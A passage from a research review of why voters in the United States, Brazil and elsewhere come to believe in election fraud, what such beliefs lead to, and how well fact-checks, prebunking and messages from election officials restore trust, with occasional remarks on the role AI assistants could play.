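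In Austria and Germany, the winner–loser gap is harder to separate from doubt specific to the populist right. Bernhard-Rump (2026), in a study summarised by Donovan and Bowler, asked whether officials count votes correctly and whether electoral boards behave properly. Supporters of the governing parties gave more favourable answers in both countries, as the winner–loser gap would predict. Doubt was also concentrated among supporters of the right-wing populist parties, the FPÖ and the AfD. But the AfD has never governed Germany, so nobody can observe how its supporters would answer with their party in government.

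The suspicion is also rarer there than in the United States. In international surveys from 2017 to 2022, 90% of Austrians said that officials usually counted votes fairly, close to the German figure and well above the American one. Only 46% of Brazilians agreed. A populist party can attract most of a country's doubters even if only a minority of the country, and of the party's own voters, believes in fraud.

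### Is there an equivalent on the left?

Donovan and Bowler cite earlier studies that found perceptions of fraud more common on the right in Australia, Britain and the United States. These findings are consistent but cover only three countries.

In Mexico, a large election dispute came from the left. Andrés Manuel López Obrador lost the 2006 presidential election by less than 0.6 percentage points, alleged fraud and refused to recognise the winner, Felipe Calderón. His supporters camped in the centre of Mexico City for weeks. A partial recount did not change the result. Many left-wing Mexicans believed, with good grounds, that the ruling party had cheated their candidate in 1988, which gave them a reason for suspicion that Trump's and Bolsonaro's supporters lacked.

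In the United States, doubt on the left often concerns access to the ballot. Before the 2020 election, only 43% of Democrats were confident that all citizens who wanted to vote would be able to. The figure rose to 71% under Joe Biden and had fallen to 53% by July 2026. A survey that covers only fraud or counting will miss most of this doubt.

Left-wing voters can follow a leader who rejects an election result, as they did in Mexico. It is unclear whether they would do so as readily as right-wing populist voters, because fewer left-wing leaders have rejected results in the countries researchers have studied.

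### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

Some respondents may say that an election was stolen to cheer for their side, without believing it. Researchers call this expressive responding, and it does happen. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017, and asked which contained more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

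Answers about election fraud seem to be more sincere. In *The Big Lie*, Fahey (2023) ran survey experiments with Republicans and independents, giving some of them prompts meant to encourage accurate answers. The prompts did not reduce agreement with false claims about the 2020 election, and in some cases agreement increased. In *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, Graham and Yair (2024) tried several techniques for detecting insincere answers and also found little sign of insincerity. None of these techniques is perfect, since a determined partisan can ignore a request for honesty. But it is also much easier to sincerely believe in fraud than to believe that a visibly smaller crowd was the larger one, because hardly anyone can check a national count for themselves.

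The Pew figures on the 2026 midterms also support this. Among Republican voters, 81% trusted the count of their own ballot and 44% trusted the count of mail ballots, which matches the accusation their leaders had made about mail voting for years. Voters who only wanted to complain about losing could have rejected every part of the election equally.

However, people can answer a poll sincerely without having a firm opinion. In October 2026, two-thirds of Republicans expected enough fraud to decide control of Congress, according to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026). In ABC's poll that month, 68% of Republicans were confident of an accurate count. If both figures are right, at least a third of Republicans held both views. The two views are compatible if fraud means that people with no right to vote cast ballots, which officials then count accurately.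 It seems more likely that many respondents had no firm opinion and answered with whatever the question brought to mind. Such loosely held doubts should be easier to strengthen or weaken than convictions.

### Which explanation fits best?

Which side lost the last election explains the almost perfect symmetry in Pew's figures up to 2024 and much of the recovery in Democrats' confidence after November 2026. It cannot explain Brazil, where the previous winners were the doubters, or why Democrats in 2024 and Republicans in 2020 reacted so differently to defeat.

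Ideology may explain the stable part of the pattern. Right-wing populists describe politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite, which gives them a reason to distrust elections they think that elite runs. Worry about illegal voting by immigrants also fits their wider programme. But ideology changes slowly. Republican confidence fell by 29 points in Pew's series between 2020 and 2022, and few Republicans can have changed their whole outlook in that time.

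Actual threats to elections explain more of Democrats' doubt than of Republicans'. AP reported that Trump had tried to overhaul voting rules through executive orders and lawsuits, including a plan to restrict postal voting that the Supreme Court kept from taking effect for the midterms. His administration had also warned California election workers that they could face prosecution. About nine in ten Democratic voters called a president's attempts to influence elections a major problem. These fears concerned things the government was openly doing, even if many people overestimated its chance of success. Republicans' main worry was ineligible voting, which about seven in ten called a major problem. There is no evidence that voting by noncitizens is widespread or has changed results.

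The feared federal interference at polling places did not happen, and Democrats' confidence rose. Either relief or their party's victory could explain the rise. Independents' responses should help show which, because they had worried too but had no party victory to celebrate. But polls disagree about whether independents' trust changed. UC San Diego found that it increased, while States United found hardly any change.

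Democrats and Republicans share some concerns about elections. In UC San Diego's winter survey, only 27% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans had at least some trust that congressional district boundaries fairly reflected what voters wanted (Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections, 2026). Semafor's *Midterm election fears run high, poll finds* (2026) reported that 56% of Republicans worried about politicians pressing officials to change results. People on both sides will therefore bring doubts to AI assistants, and some of those doubts will be reasonable. An assistant that treated them all as misinformation would be wrong about the facts and would probably lose the trust of the people it was trying to reassure.

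Leaders' claims of fraud best explain the difference that remains. They fit how quickly Republican confidence fell in 2020, the special distrust of mail ballots, and the doubts Bolsonaro's voters had before any defeat. But leaders usually allege fraud when they lose or expect to, so the effect of their claims is hard to separate from the effect of losing. Leaders may also be responding to voters who want to hear such claims. In a UC San Diego survey after the midterms, only 15% of Republicans said politicians were talking about voter fraud too much.

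The 2026 midterms came close to separating the effect of losing from the effect of leaders' accusations. Trump said on election night that he would accept the result, and prominent losing candidates conceded. A few days later he asked online whether anybody believed the election had been honest. Republican trust ended up well above its 2020 level but well below that of Democrats in 2024, roughly what one would expect from a half-hearted concession after six years of accusations.

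## How do fraud beliefs spread, and what do they lead to?

Because researchers randomly choose who sees a leader's fraud claims, experiments can separate the effect of those claims from the effect of losing, which polls cannot do. In these experiments, a handful of social media posts was enough to lower trust among the leader's own supporters. It is much harder to show what people do as a result.

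### How a claim becomes a common belief

Voters see their own polling place, but not officials maintaining the electoral roll, testing machines, storing ballots or auditing the count. Elections are technical, out of sight, important and disputed between the parties, and Coll, Torres and Tokos (2026) note in *Electoral Race Card* that people rely most on political leaders when a subject has all four of these traits.

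A leader's claim spreads further when other politicians repeat it. Kimball, Manion and Udani argue that Donald Trump triggered the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and that Republicans who repeated his fraud claims made it worse. Hostility between the parties had already made many voters receptive to those claims.

News outlets and ordinary users then pass the claim on, often to reject it. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout*, matched Twitter accounts in Georgia to official voting records. Of 7,324 users who were active before and after the 2020 election, 558 liked or shared posts promoting fraud claims, and 1,071 liked or shared posts rejecting them. Twitter users are not typical voters, but fraud beliefs do not seem to have spread for lack of rebuttals. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues similarly found, in national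 data on what Americans read online around the 2020 and 2022 elections, that accurate information was available and very one-sided news diets were rare.

Real mistakes make false claims more convincing. On election night in 2020, the first results from Antrim County, Michigan, a strongly Republican area, wrongly showed Joe Biden ahead because officials had not updated all their equipment after a late change to the ballot. They corrected the figures, and a hand count confirmed that Donald Trump had won the county. Trump's allies still presented the error as proof that voting machines had switched votes across the country, and anyone who checked would have found that the county had in fact reported wrong figures.

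Some errors are also serious. Austria's constitutional court annulled the 2016 presidential run-off because officials had broken the rules for handling postal votes, although it found no evidence of manipulation. The Freedom Party candidate, who had lost the run-off, lost the repeat vote by a wider margin.

Whether people believe an accusation of election fraud can depend on which party the fraud would hurt. In an experiment during the 2016 US campaign, participants read stories about attempts to rig the election. According to Good Authority's *Allegations of fraud weakened voter confidence in the 2016 election*, the stories changed beliefs about fraud only when the fraud would have hurt the reader's own party. Democrats who read that Russia was trying to rig the vote for Trump became less confident in the election and less willing to accept the result. Voters in both parties can therefore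 respond to accusations of fraud against their own side.

### What eight tweets can do

The best-known test is *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021). Just after the 2018 midterms, while officials were still counting votes, Trump, Florida governor Rick Scott and senators Marco Rubio and Lindsey Graham alleged fraud. The researchers surveyed 4,283 Americans online that December and January and showed some of them the politicians' real tweets.

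Each person saw one of four sets of tweets, chosen at random. One set had nothing to do with politics, another contained four fraud allegations, and a third contained eight. The fourth contained four allegations followed by four tweets from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the *New York Times* showing that the claims were unfounded. Everyone then answered seven questions about election integrity, which the researchers combined into one measure of confidence. The table shows how much lower confidence was in each group, in standard deviations, than among people who saw the non-political tweets.

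| Group | Four fraud tweets | Four fraud tweets and four fact-checks | Eight fraud tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Republicans | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| People who approved of Trump | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

A fall of 0.34 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 37th percentile, which is a large drop for eight tweets. Democrats' confidence did not fall significantly.

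The fact-checks did not restore confidence. In the whole sample, confidence fell somewhat less among people who saw them, but chance could explain the difference, and among Republicans there was hardly any difference. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, so it does not rule one out.

The tweets did fairly specific damage. They did not change people's views on whether ballots were secure from tampering, which none of them had questioned, or reduce support for democracy as a system. But another survey experiment, summarised in Political Science Now's *Trump and Trust*, found more negative attitudes towards democracy after people read fraud claims. The two studies used different questions, and it is easier to make people unhappy with how democracy is working than to make them want army rule.

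Berlinski and colleagues measured confidence right after participants saw the tweets, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the comparison group had also lived through weeks of real allegations, so the measured effect was probably smaller than the effect of hearing such claims for the first time.

### Trump's tweets before the 2020 election

For *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same Americans up to four times in October 2020. The 2,151 people who took part in the experiment read 40 of Trump's tweets over two sessions. For a third of them, 20 of the tweets attacked the integrity of the election.

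The attacks lowered trust by 0.24 standard deviations among people who approved of Trump and raised it by 0.11 among people who disapproved of him, with no effect on average. People who dislike a leader may defend whatever he attacks, so a fraud claim can widen the gap between his supporters and opponents without changing the national average.

Trump supporters' belief that elections were rigged against their party also rose, by 0.43 points on a six-point scale in the first session and by 0.24 on average. Their agreement that losers should accept defeat peacefully fell, but only in the first session. This was the study's closest measure of losers' consent, and the effect on it was weaker and shorter-lived than the effect on trust.

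Fraud claims can lower trust even among people who don't share the accusers' party. According to Coll and colleagues' summary, Lyons and Workman (2022) found this when they tested claims that described an organised conspiracy, though trust fell most among people who did share the accusers' party.

Winning can cancel the effect of fraud claims on a candidate's own supporters. Trump repeatedly called the 2016 election rigged before he won it. Berlinski and colleagues cite surveys that followed the same voters through that election and found that his voters' confidence did not measurably change during the campaign, then rose after the result. The experiments show that leaders' claims can cause doubt, but the claims probably do most harm when the leader then loses.

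### Accusations with a racial target

Many of the 2020 fraud accusations were about cities with large Black or Latino populations, such as Detroit, Philadelphia and Atlanta, or claimed that illegal immigrants had voted. Coll and colleagues studied whether such claims particularly affected white Americans who felt much warmer towards white people than towards other groups. They used survey answers that about 1,900 white Americans gave in both 2016 and 2020. Between the two years, just under a third became less sure that officials counted votes fairly, just over a quarter became more sure, and 42% did not change.

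Confidence fell more among people with a larger gap in how they felt about racial groups. A one-unit difference in that gap, on a scale from −1 to 1, was associated with a fall of 7.8 points out of 100 when the comparison group was Black Americans, 7.0 when it was Latinos and 5.3 when it was illegal immigrants. The same difference in the gap between feelings about the two parties' leaders was associated with a fall of 4.4 points.

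The relationship was weaker for most people than these figures suggest. The average respondent felt almost equally warm towards white, Black and Latino Americans, and respondents typically differed from one another by only about a fifth of a unit, which corresponds to a point or two of confidence.

The study is also correlational. It did not measure which claims people had heard, and Coll and colleagues accept that something else about 2020 could explain the pattern. They expected a stronger relationship among Republicans, who were more likely to trust the politicians making the claims, but did not find one.

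*The Racist Foundation of the Big Lie of a Stolen Election* (Morris, 2025) describes an experiment in which Morris and Ian Shapiro showed about 1,500 white Americans an invented news story. Some read about alleged fraud in a mostly white city, some read about the same in a mostly Black city, and some read a story with no allegation. White Republicans found the accusation considerably more believable when the city was mostly Black. The race of the accused can therefore make a fraud claim more convincing, although the experiment does not show how much of the doubt about the 2020 election came from race.

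### Do believers stop voting?

Someone who thinks the count is rigged has little reason to vote. Georgia held run-offs for both its US Senate seats on 5 January 2021, after Trump had spent two months claiming that the state's November count was fraudulent. About 748,000 people who had voted in November did not vote in the run-offs, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The Republicans lost both seats and control of the Senate.

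Turnout normally falls in a run-off, so researchers looked for a larger fall among Trump's supporters. *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?* (Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk, 2025) used voters' demographic characteristics to estimate how likely each was to support Trump. Turnout fell by 1.7 percentage points more among his likely supporters than among other voters. *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the difference was less than one point in the 2022 Senate run-off.

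Trump won about 2.46 million votes in Georgia in November 2020, so a loss of 1.7 points would be roughly 42,000 votes. The Republican in the closer of the state's two Senate runoffs lost by about 55,000. Trump's fraud claims may have lost his party votes, but on this estimate they probably did not change which party controlled the Senate.

Green and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern on Twitter. Turnout was about 1.5 percentage points lower than expected among people who liked or shared fraud claims, though that difference could be due to chance. It was 2.4 points higher than expected among people who endorsed posts rejecting the claims.

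All this evidence is correlational. Trump's supporters might have stayed at home because he was not on the ballot, or because they were dispirited after losing the presidency. The second explanation fits poorly with Georgia's 2008 run-off, when the Republican candidate's lead grew from 3 points to almost 15 even though the party had just lost the presidency. An experiment is unlikely to settle the matter, because Green and colleagues consider it unethical to expose people at random to claims that might stop them voting.

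### Voting laws, threats and refusals to concede

In March 2021, Georgia's Republican legislators passed SB 202, a law that changed many of the state's voting rules. No Democrat voted for it. The legislators justified the changes in the law's text partly by citing voters' lack of confidence, which politicians had helped to create. *Winners, Losers, and Voter Confidence in Response to Partisan Electoral Reform* (2024) reports that the law raised confidence in Georgia's elections among Republicans, the people it was aimed at, but not among Democrats.

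Georgia is a single case, and its legislators may have had other motives. Green and colleagues cite research showing that voter ID laws pass more often in competitive states under Republican control, which suggests that party advantage matters as well as belief in fraud. Evidence about the public is correlational. *Does Racial Civic Pride Differentially Shape White and Non-White Views* links belief in 2020 election fraud to support for restrictive election policies, but people who already want stricter rules may also be more inclined to believe in fraud.

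The evidence on threats to election officials comes mainly from individual cases. The link between an accusation against named people and the threats they receive can be unusually clear in these cases, but they don't show how often such accusations lead to threats. After the 2020 election, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani falsely accused two Black election workers in Atlanta, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of passing around a USB drive "like they were vials of heroin or cocaine". Strangers then sent the women racist threats that repeated the accusations, and Freeman left her home for her safety. In 2023 a jury awarded them $148 million.

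Candidates who refuse to concede are usually a source of fraud beliefs. They may also be responding to supporters who already hold those beliefs, and nobody has separated the two effects. Prabowo Subianto lost Indonesia's 2019 presidential election, claimed fraud and refused to concede, and deadly riots followed in Jakarta. Yet Indonesians had the highest confidence in elections of the 38 democracies that Donovan and Bowler compared, so a candidate does not need a distrustful public to reject a result. Refusing to concede did little harm to Prabowo's career. He joined the winner's cabinet within months and won the presidency in 2024.

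Promoting false claims about elections has sometimes hurt American candidates. Protect Democracy's *Tuesday's election will be one final test of election denialism* (2022) notes that several candidates who had promoted falsehoods about the 2020 election lost close races in 2022. Two of them, Blake Masters in Arizona and Tudor Dixon in Michigan, conceded, which shows that politicians who deny someone else's defeat can still accept their own.

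### Do fraud claims make people favour violence?

Experiments disagree on whether fraud claims increase support for political violence. In Clayton and colleagues' study, Trump's attacks on the election did not measurably change that support, even among people who approved of him. In a study by James Piazza, described in PsyPost's *Election fraud claims heighten support for violence among Republicans but not Democrats*, allegations that Democrats had committed fraud increased Republicans' support for violence, but allegations against Republicans did not have the same effect on Democrats.

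Neither result is much evidence of who would attack a parliament. Surveys measure what people will endorse, and some who would never endorse violence in a questionnaire may still join a violent crowd. Clayton and colleagues also warn that their sample would contain very few of the extremists a leader might incite. A claim could leave average opinion unchanged and still move a few thousand people to violence.

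### Washington, Brasília and Seoul

Belief in fraud was central to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The attack followed what *Beyond the Trump Presidency* (2025) calls a months-long campaign by Trump and his allies to delegitimise the election result. Trump invited supporters to Washington for the day Congress would certify Biden's victory, repeated the fraud claims in a speech and told the crowd to march to the Capitol. This gave believers a deadline, a place to go and a reason to think they could still change the outcome.

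In January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace in Brasília. Many had camped outside army bases for weeks, asking the armed forces to intervene. They justified their actions with Bolsonaro's attacks on the reliability of the voting machines, but he was in Florida and had not publicly called for the attack. Lula's victory had already been certified, so the crowd's hopes depended on the army, which did not act. In 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup.

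In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law after months of conflict with the opposition-controlled legislature. Donovan and Bowler attribute the declaration to his frustration with the legislature and do not mention fraud. But fraud claims also played some part, since Yoon sent troops to the National Election Commission and later said he had wanted its systems inspected. The claims may have been a sincere motive or a pretext, but either way, he was not responding to pressure from disappointed voters. The legislature overturned the decree within hours. The following month, some of his supporters stormed a Seoul court that had extended his detention.

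### Why most believers never act

Tens of millions of Americans thought the 2020 election was fraudulent, but only about 2,000 people, fewer than one in ten thousand of those believers, entered the Capitol. The belief alone is therefore a very poor predictor of what a person will do. It can discourage people from taking part in politics or push them to act. Some of Trump's supporters in Georgia may have stayed at home during the Senate runoffs on 5 January 2021 because they thought voting was pointless, and the next day others tried to stop Congress from certifying the presidential result.

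Studying only countries where an attack happened would exaggerate the danger of fraud beliefs. Many Republicans still believed in November 2022 that the 2020 election had been stolen, and some of their candidates lost and alleged fraud again, but no crowd attacked the Capitol. In Mexico in 2006, López Obrador led supporters who believed the election had been stolen into a largely peaceful protest. These cases differed most in what leaders asked people to do and whether there was a moment when action seemed likely to work.

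Mobilisation is only part of the explanation. The Brasília attack went ahead without a public order because the camps had already gathered committed supporters who expected the army to help. Some participants might also have protested out of hostility to the winner alone, as many Germans said they would in Blais and colleagues' survey, which never mentioned fraud. But believing in fraud lets such people justify breaking the law as defending an election.

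An AI assistant could change how many people believe a fraud claim, but it has little influence over a politician who decides to summon a crowd, and very few believers are enough to form one. If assistants had persuaded one in ten of the people who doubted the 2020 result that it was legitimate, tens of millions would still have doubted it, and a few thousand of them could still have marched on the Capitol. A change of that size would matter more for voter turnout and for politicians deciding whether a fraud claim would win them votes.

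## Do corrections restore trust in elections?

Most research on correcting fraud beliefs has tested messages that are the same for everyone, such as articles, videos and postcards. AI assistants can draw on the same facts, so this research shows how well those facts work without a conversation. Debunking corrects a false claim after people have encountered it, while prebunking gives them accurate information beforehand, sometimes with a warning that others may try to mislead them. The two overlap in practice, because by 2021 nearly every American had heard the claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

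### Experiments in the United States and Brazil

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments. In the first, 3,772 Americans read an introduction and four short articles in the weeks before the 2022 midterms. One group's articles were credible source corrections, which come from people speaking against their own political interest. They described Republican leaders saying that Joe Biden had won in 2020, Republican judges rejecting Donald Trump's lawsuits, Trump's attorney general finding no widespread fraud, and Republican governors certifying Biden's victories.

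Another group read prebunking articles adapted from the website of the federal cybersecurity agency. The articles explained the safeguards for postal ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and the electoral roll, and each began with a warning about groups that mislead voters. A comparison group read about subjects such as cooking sauces and hiking.

The second experiment used the same design with 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, seven weeks after the attack in Brasília. Most of the credible sources were allies of Jair Bolsonaro who had accepted his defeat, including his son Flávio, a senator. The prebunking articles used material from Brazil's electoral court.

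| Share who agreed | No correction | Credible sources | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden was the rightful winner: all Americans | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Biden was the rightful winner: Republicans | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Confident in Brazil's 2022 election: all Brazilians | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Confident in Brazil's 2022 election: the third who liked Bolsonaro most | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

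The average effect among Americans looks small partly because 61% of participants had already said that Biden was definitely the rightful winner, so a correction could not increase their acceptance. Republicans had more room to change, and their 11-point rise in recognition of Biden as the winner is large for five short texts. Recognizing a particular winner is also closer to losers' consent than general confidence in elections is. But 56% of the Republicans who had just read about their own party's judges and governors still did not accept Biden's victory.

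Prebunking and corrections from credible sources worked about equally well in the United States. Credible sources did more to strengthen the belief that Biden had won, and prebunking did more to lower estimates of how common fraud was. In Brazil, prebunking reduced belief in fraud on every measure, while credible sources mostly did not. Carey and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. The American articles could cite finished court cases and a detailed report by senior Republicans, while the Brazilian ones relied on statements politicians made soon after the vote.

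The prebunking articles combined facts with a warning, so the team ran a third experiment in January 2023, again with members of the American panel, to separate the effects of the two. Belief in false statements about elections was 19.5% in the comparison group, 12.3% among people who read the facts with the warning, and 10.6% among those who read the facts alone. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%, in the same order.

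The warning therefore added little, and among Republicans it made the facts less effective at reducing false beliefs. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Notre Dame's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people warned that someone may mislead them "can become more skeptical of the message itself". In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), his co-author Brendan Nyhan credits the new facts for prebunking's success.

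Knowledge improved much more than confidence did. In the comparison group, 86.8% of people were already confident in the 2022 election, and the share was the same among those who read the facts alone. More detailed scales showed slight improvements on five of six measures of confidence and fraud belief when the articles carried no warning, and on none when they carried one. But the two versions differed clearly on only one of the six measures, so the evidence that warnings are unnecessary is stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

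### Why correcting one claim leaves the suspicion in place

Fact-checkers usually address one accusation at a time. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, by much the same research team, tested this approach using a dispute over Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Ballot-printing problems had disrupted voting in Maricopa County. The losing Republican, Kari Lake, and her allies claimed the problems were part of a plot to suppress votes in conservative areas and had handed victory to the Democrat, Katie Hobbs.

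In December 2022, about 2,900 Americans read either an Associated Press fact-check or an article about birdwatching. The fact-check explained that the problems had not been confined to conservative areas, and belief that they had been fell by 0.27 points on a four-point scale. Belief that Hobbs was not the rightful winner fell by only 0.06 points, though more than half of those who read about birdwatching already strongly rejected that idea.

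Confidence in American elections did not rise, and estimates of how common fraud was in 2020 did not fall. The study was large enough to rule out an average gain in confidence of more than about two hundredths of a point on a four-point scale. Berlinski and colleagues' fact-checks had also failed to restore confidence, but their study could not show whether readers had believed the fact-checks. In Arizona, readers learned the correction, but their wider distrust stayed the same.

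One explanation is that this response is reasonable. What happened to the printers in one Arizona county is very little evidence about postal ballots in Pennsylvania. A person who believes that fraud is common has usually heard dozens of accusations, so learning that one is false should not change their overall conclusion much.

A less flattering explanation is that people seldom check whether their beliefs are consistent. Carey and colleagues draw on older research suggesting that people answer survey questions with whatever comes to mind. Someone who remembers the fact-check when asked about Maricopa County may instead remember years of speeches when asked about American elections. People can also accept a fact and explain it in a way that protects their general view. In Martin Bisgaard's research on the economy, partisans accepted new figures and then changed their minds about who deserved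 the credit or blame.

Fact-checks work better when they address a wider range of claims. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) showed people six fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election, three of which dealt with American elections in general. Confidence in the 2020 election rose overall, but not among Republicans.

Facts about how officials secure elections have an advantage here, because one fact can answer many accusations. A voter who learns how their state checks postal ballots has a reason to doubt each new story about forged ballots there. Such facts are also more likely to be new to voters. By late 2022 almost every American had heard that Biden won, and Trump's supporters had heard arguments against that claim, but few people knew how voting machines are certified.

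Research on refugee policy points the same way. Thorson and Abdelaaty (2023) corrected Americans' false beliefs and found that learning what the policy contained made people more supportive of refugees, while learning about its outcomes did not have a similar effect. No election study has separated information about procedure from information about results as cleanly. In the American and Brazilian experiments, the articles about procedure also came from different kinds of source than the articles about who won, so the source may explain some of the difference in their effects. In the United States, the articles about who won did more to change Republicans' views on whether Biden was the rightful winner.

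### Do corrections backfire?

Many researchers and journalists used to worry that corrections could strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken. In 2010 Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Other researchers could seldom reproduce this "backfire effect." Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign of it.

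Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that false political beliefs last because the effects of corrections wear off and politicians and the media keep repeating the same claims, not because corrections backfire. The election experiments support him. The people most inclined to believe in fraud usually shifted their beliefs furthest towards the evidence, although they also had the most room to shift.

Corrections can have other unwanted effects. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that some prebunking may slightly lower trust in genuine news. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) describes an experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms. Telling people that both parties oversee the electoral process raised trust by 5 percentage points but reduced turnout by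 1.4 points, with moderate Republicans especially likely to stay at home. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters felt less need to take part.

### Election officials as messengers

American election officials have made videos and posters about how they protect the vote. Gaudette, Hill and colleagues (2025) estimate that one 30-second official message raised trust in elections by about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans (*Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization?*).

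In *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) worked with officials to find out which features of these messages matter. They started with a television interview in which Stephen Richer, then Maricopa County's recorder, explained how the county counts votes. Richer then repeated nearly the same words in a studio, in similar clothes, for a version that looked like an advertisement. Among 4,538 Americans, both versions raised trust in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale, so officials without an advertising budget can use the local news instead. Neither version raised trust in elections elsewhere by much.

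The next experiment compared a federal agency's video with versions that California, Idaho and Iowa had adapted by adding the state's name and map. The state versions raised trust in that state's elections by 0.16 points more than the federal one, and made no difference to trust in other elections. The mention of the state, which the survey then asked about, may have mattered more than a preference for hearing from state officials, since people who lived in the state did not respond more strongly than anyone else.

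The last experiment tested posters and videos for election officials in the San Francisco Bay Area before their release. None of the three posters had a detectable effect, and the officials then used them less. A video explaining that officials check each vote four times raised trust in the count in Contra Costa County by 0.17 points. Another, which quickly listed 48 security steps, raised it by only 0.08. A few memorable safeguards seem to reassure people more than a long list, although one pair of videos is weak evidence for a general rule.

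Officials can also explain in advance why something that looks suspicious will happen. News organisations took six days to declare a winner in Arizona's 2022 race for governor. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 10,000 Americans and told some of them about this delay, without mentioning fraud. Half the participants first watched a 40-second video in which Arizona's secretary of state explained why accurate counting takes time. The table shows the share in each group who trusted Arizona's elections "a lot" or "some".

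| | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Watched the video | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Hearing about the delay reduced trust, even though nobody suggested that anything was wrong. Trust fell by almost 10 points among Republicans and under 4 among Democrats, perhaps because Republicans had heard more claims linking slow counts to fraud. The video restored about 4 of the 6.5 points lost overall, and it raised trust most among Republicans. It also raised trust among people who had not heard about the delay, so it seems to have reassured people about more than slow counting.

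### What happens outside surveys

People in survey experiments have to pay attention. Carey and colleagues kept each article on the screen for at least ten seconds, then asked a question about it and made people who answered wrongly read it again. By contrast, a voter can throw away a postcard without reading it. In 2023, Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues warned in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* that researchers still knew little about what such messages do in real life.

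In 2025, Stein, Malhotra, Kousser and Hill presented a large Texas experiment in which a public information campaign did not increase trust among sceptical conservatives (*Can a public information campaign increase trust in elections?*). According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the researchers used a machine learning model to identify about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections. From late September 2024 until just before the presidential election, a randomly chosen half of them received online videos, text messages, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about how Texas officials enforce election law.

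The campaign did not increase turnout. Among about 6,400 voters surveyed a month after the campaign began, it did not raise general confidence in elections or reduce the belief that noncitizens often vote illegally. It may have slightly increased trust in postal voting. Donovan and Bowler cite the experiment as a reason to doubt that the gains in survey experiments carry over to real life.

Many of these voters may never have noticed the messages, since the estimate averages over everyone the campaign targeted. Or they may have noticed them and remained unconvinced during a presidential campaign full of fraud claims. The published summaries do not show which explanation is right. The first would call for a better way of reaching voters, and the second for a better argument or a different messenger.

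Cao and Athey's experiment shows that a message can raise trust outside an ordinary survey, but it did not target committed sceptics in the same way. UC San Diego researchers found that two-hour tours of Maricopa County's election facilities also increased trust, most of all among visitors who arrived sceptical. Guides show visitors the ballot vault and the counting centre and answer their questions. But few of the people who most distrust elections will ever take such a tour.

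### How long the effects last

Some corrections have no measurable effect after a week. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, people who watched a federal video about election security became more trusting, even if they then watched a video of Trump alleging fraud. People who watched only the Trump video became less trusting. A week later, the researchers found no evidence of any of these effects. The effect of a single false accusation may therefore fade as quickly as that of a single correction, in which case lasting distrust depends on how often people hear the accusations.

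Other effects lasted longer but usually shrank. The Arizona fact-check's effect on belief in the claim about conservative areas fell from 0.27 to 0.11 points in about six weeks, and its effect on belief in Hobbs's victory was no longer detectable. In the first American experiment, most effects of the credible source articles were no longer detectable by December, but people who had read the prebunking articles still thought fraud in 2020 was less common than the comparison group did. However, the later estimates were too imprecise to show that either kind of article had lost part of its effect, so the finding that prebunking lasts longer is only tentative.

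Much more extensive corrections have a larger lasting effect. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, gave 871 conservative Republicans a long course in the four days before the 2024 election. Half studied about 24 units on election integrity, and the rest studied the branches of government. Participants earned an average of $8.85, partly for correct answers about the material but never for changing their opinions. The election course rejected false claims from both parties, including the claim that Trump's campaign had worked with Russia to alter vote totals in 2016. Participants could also ask an AI helper questions, so the study did not test written material alone.

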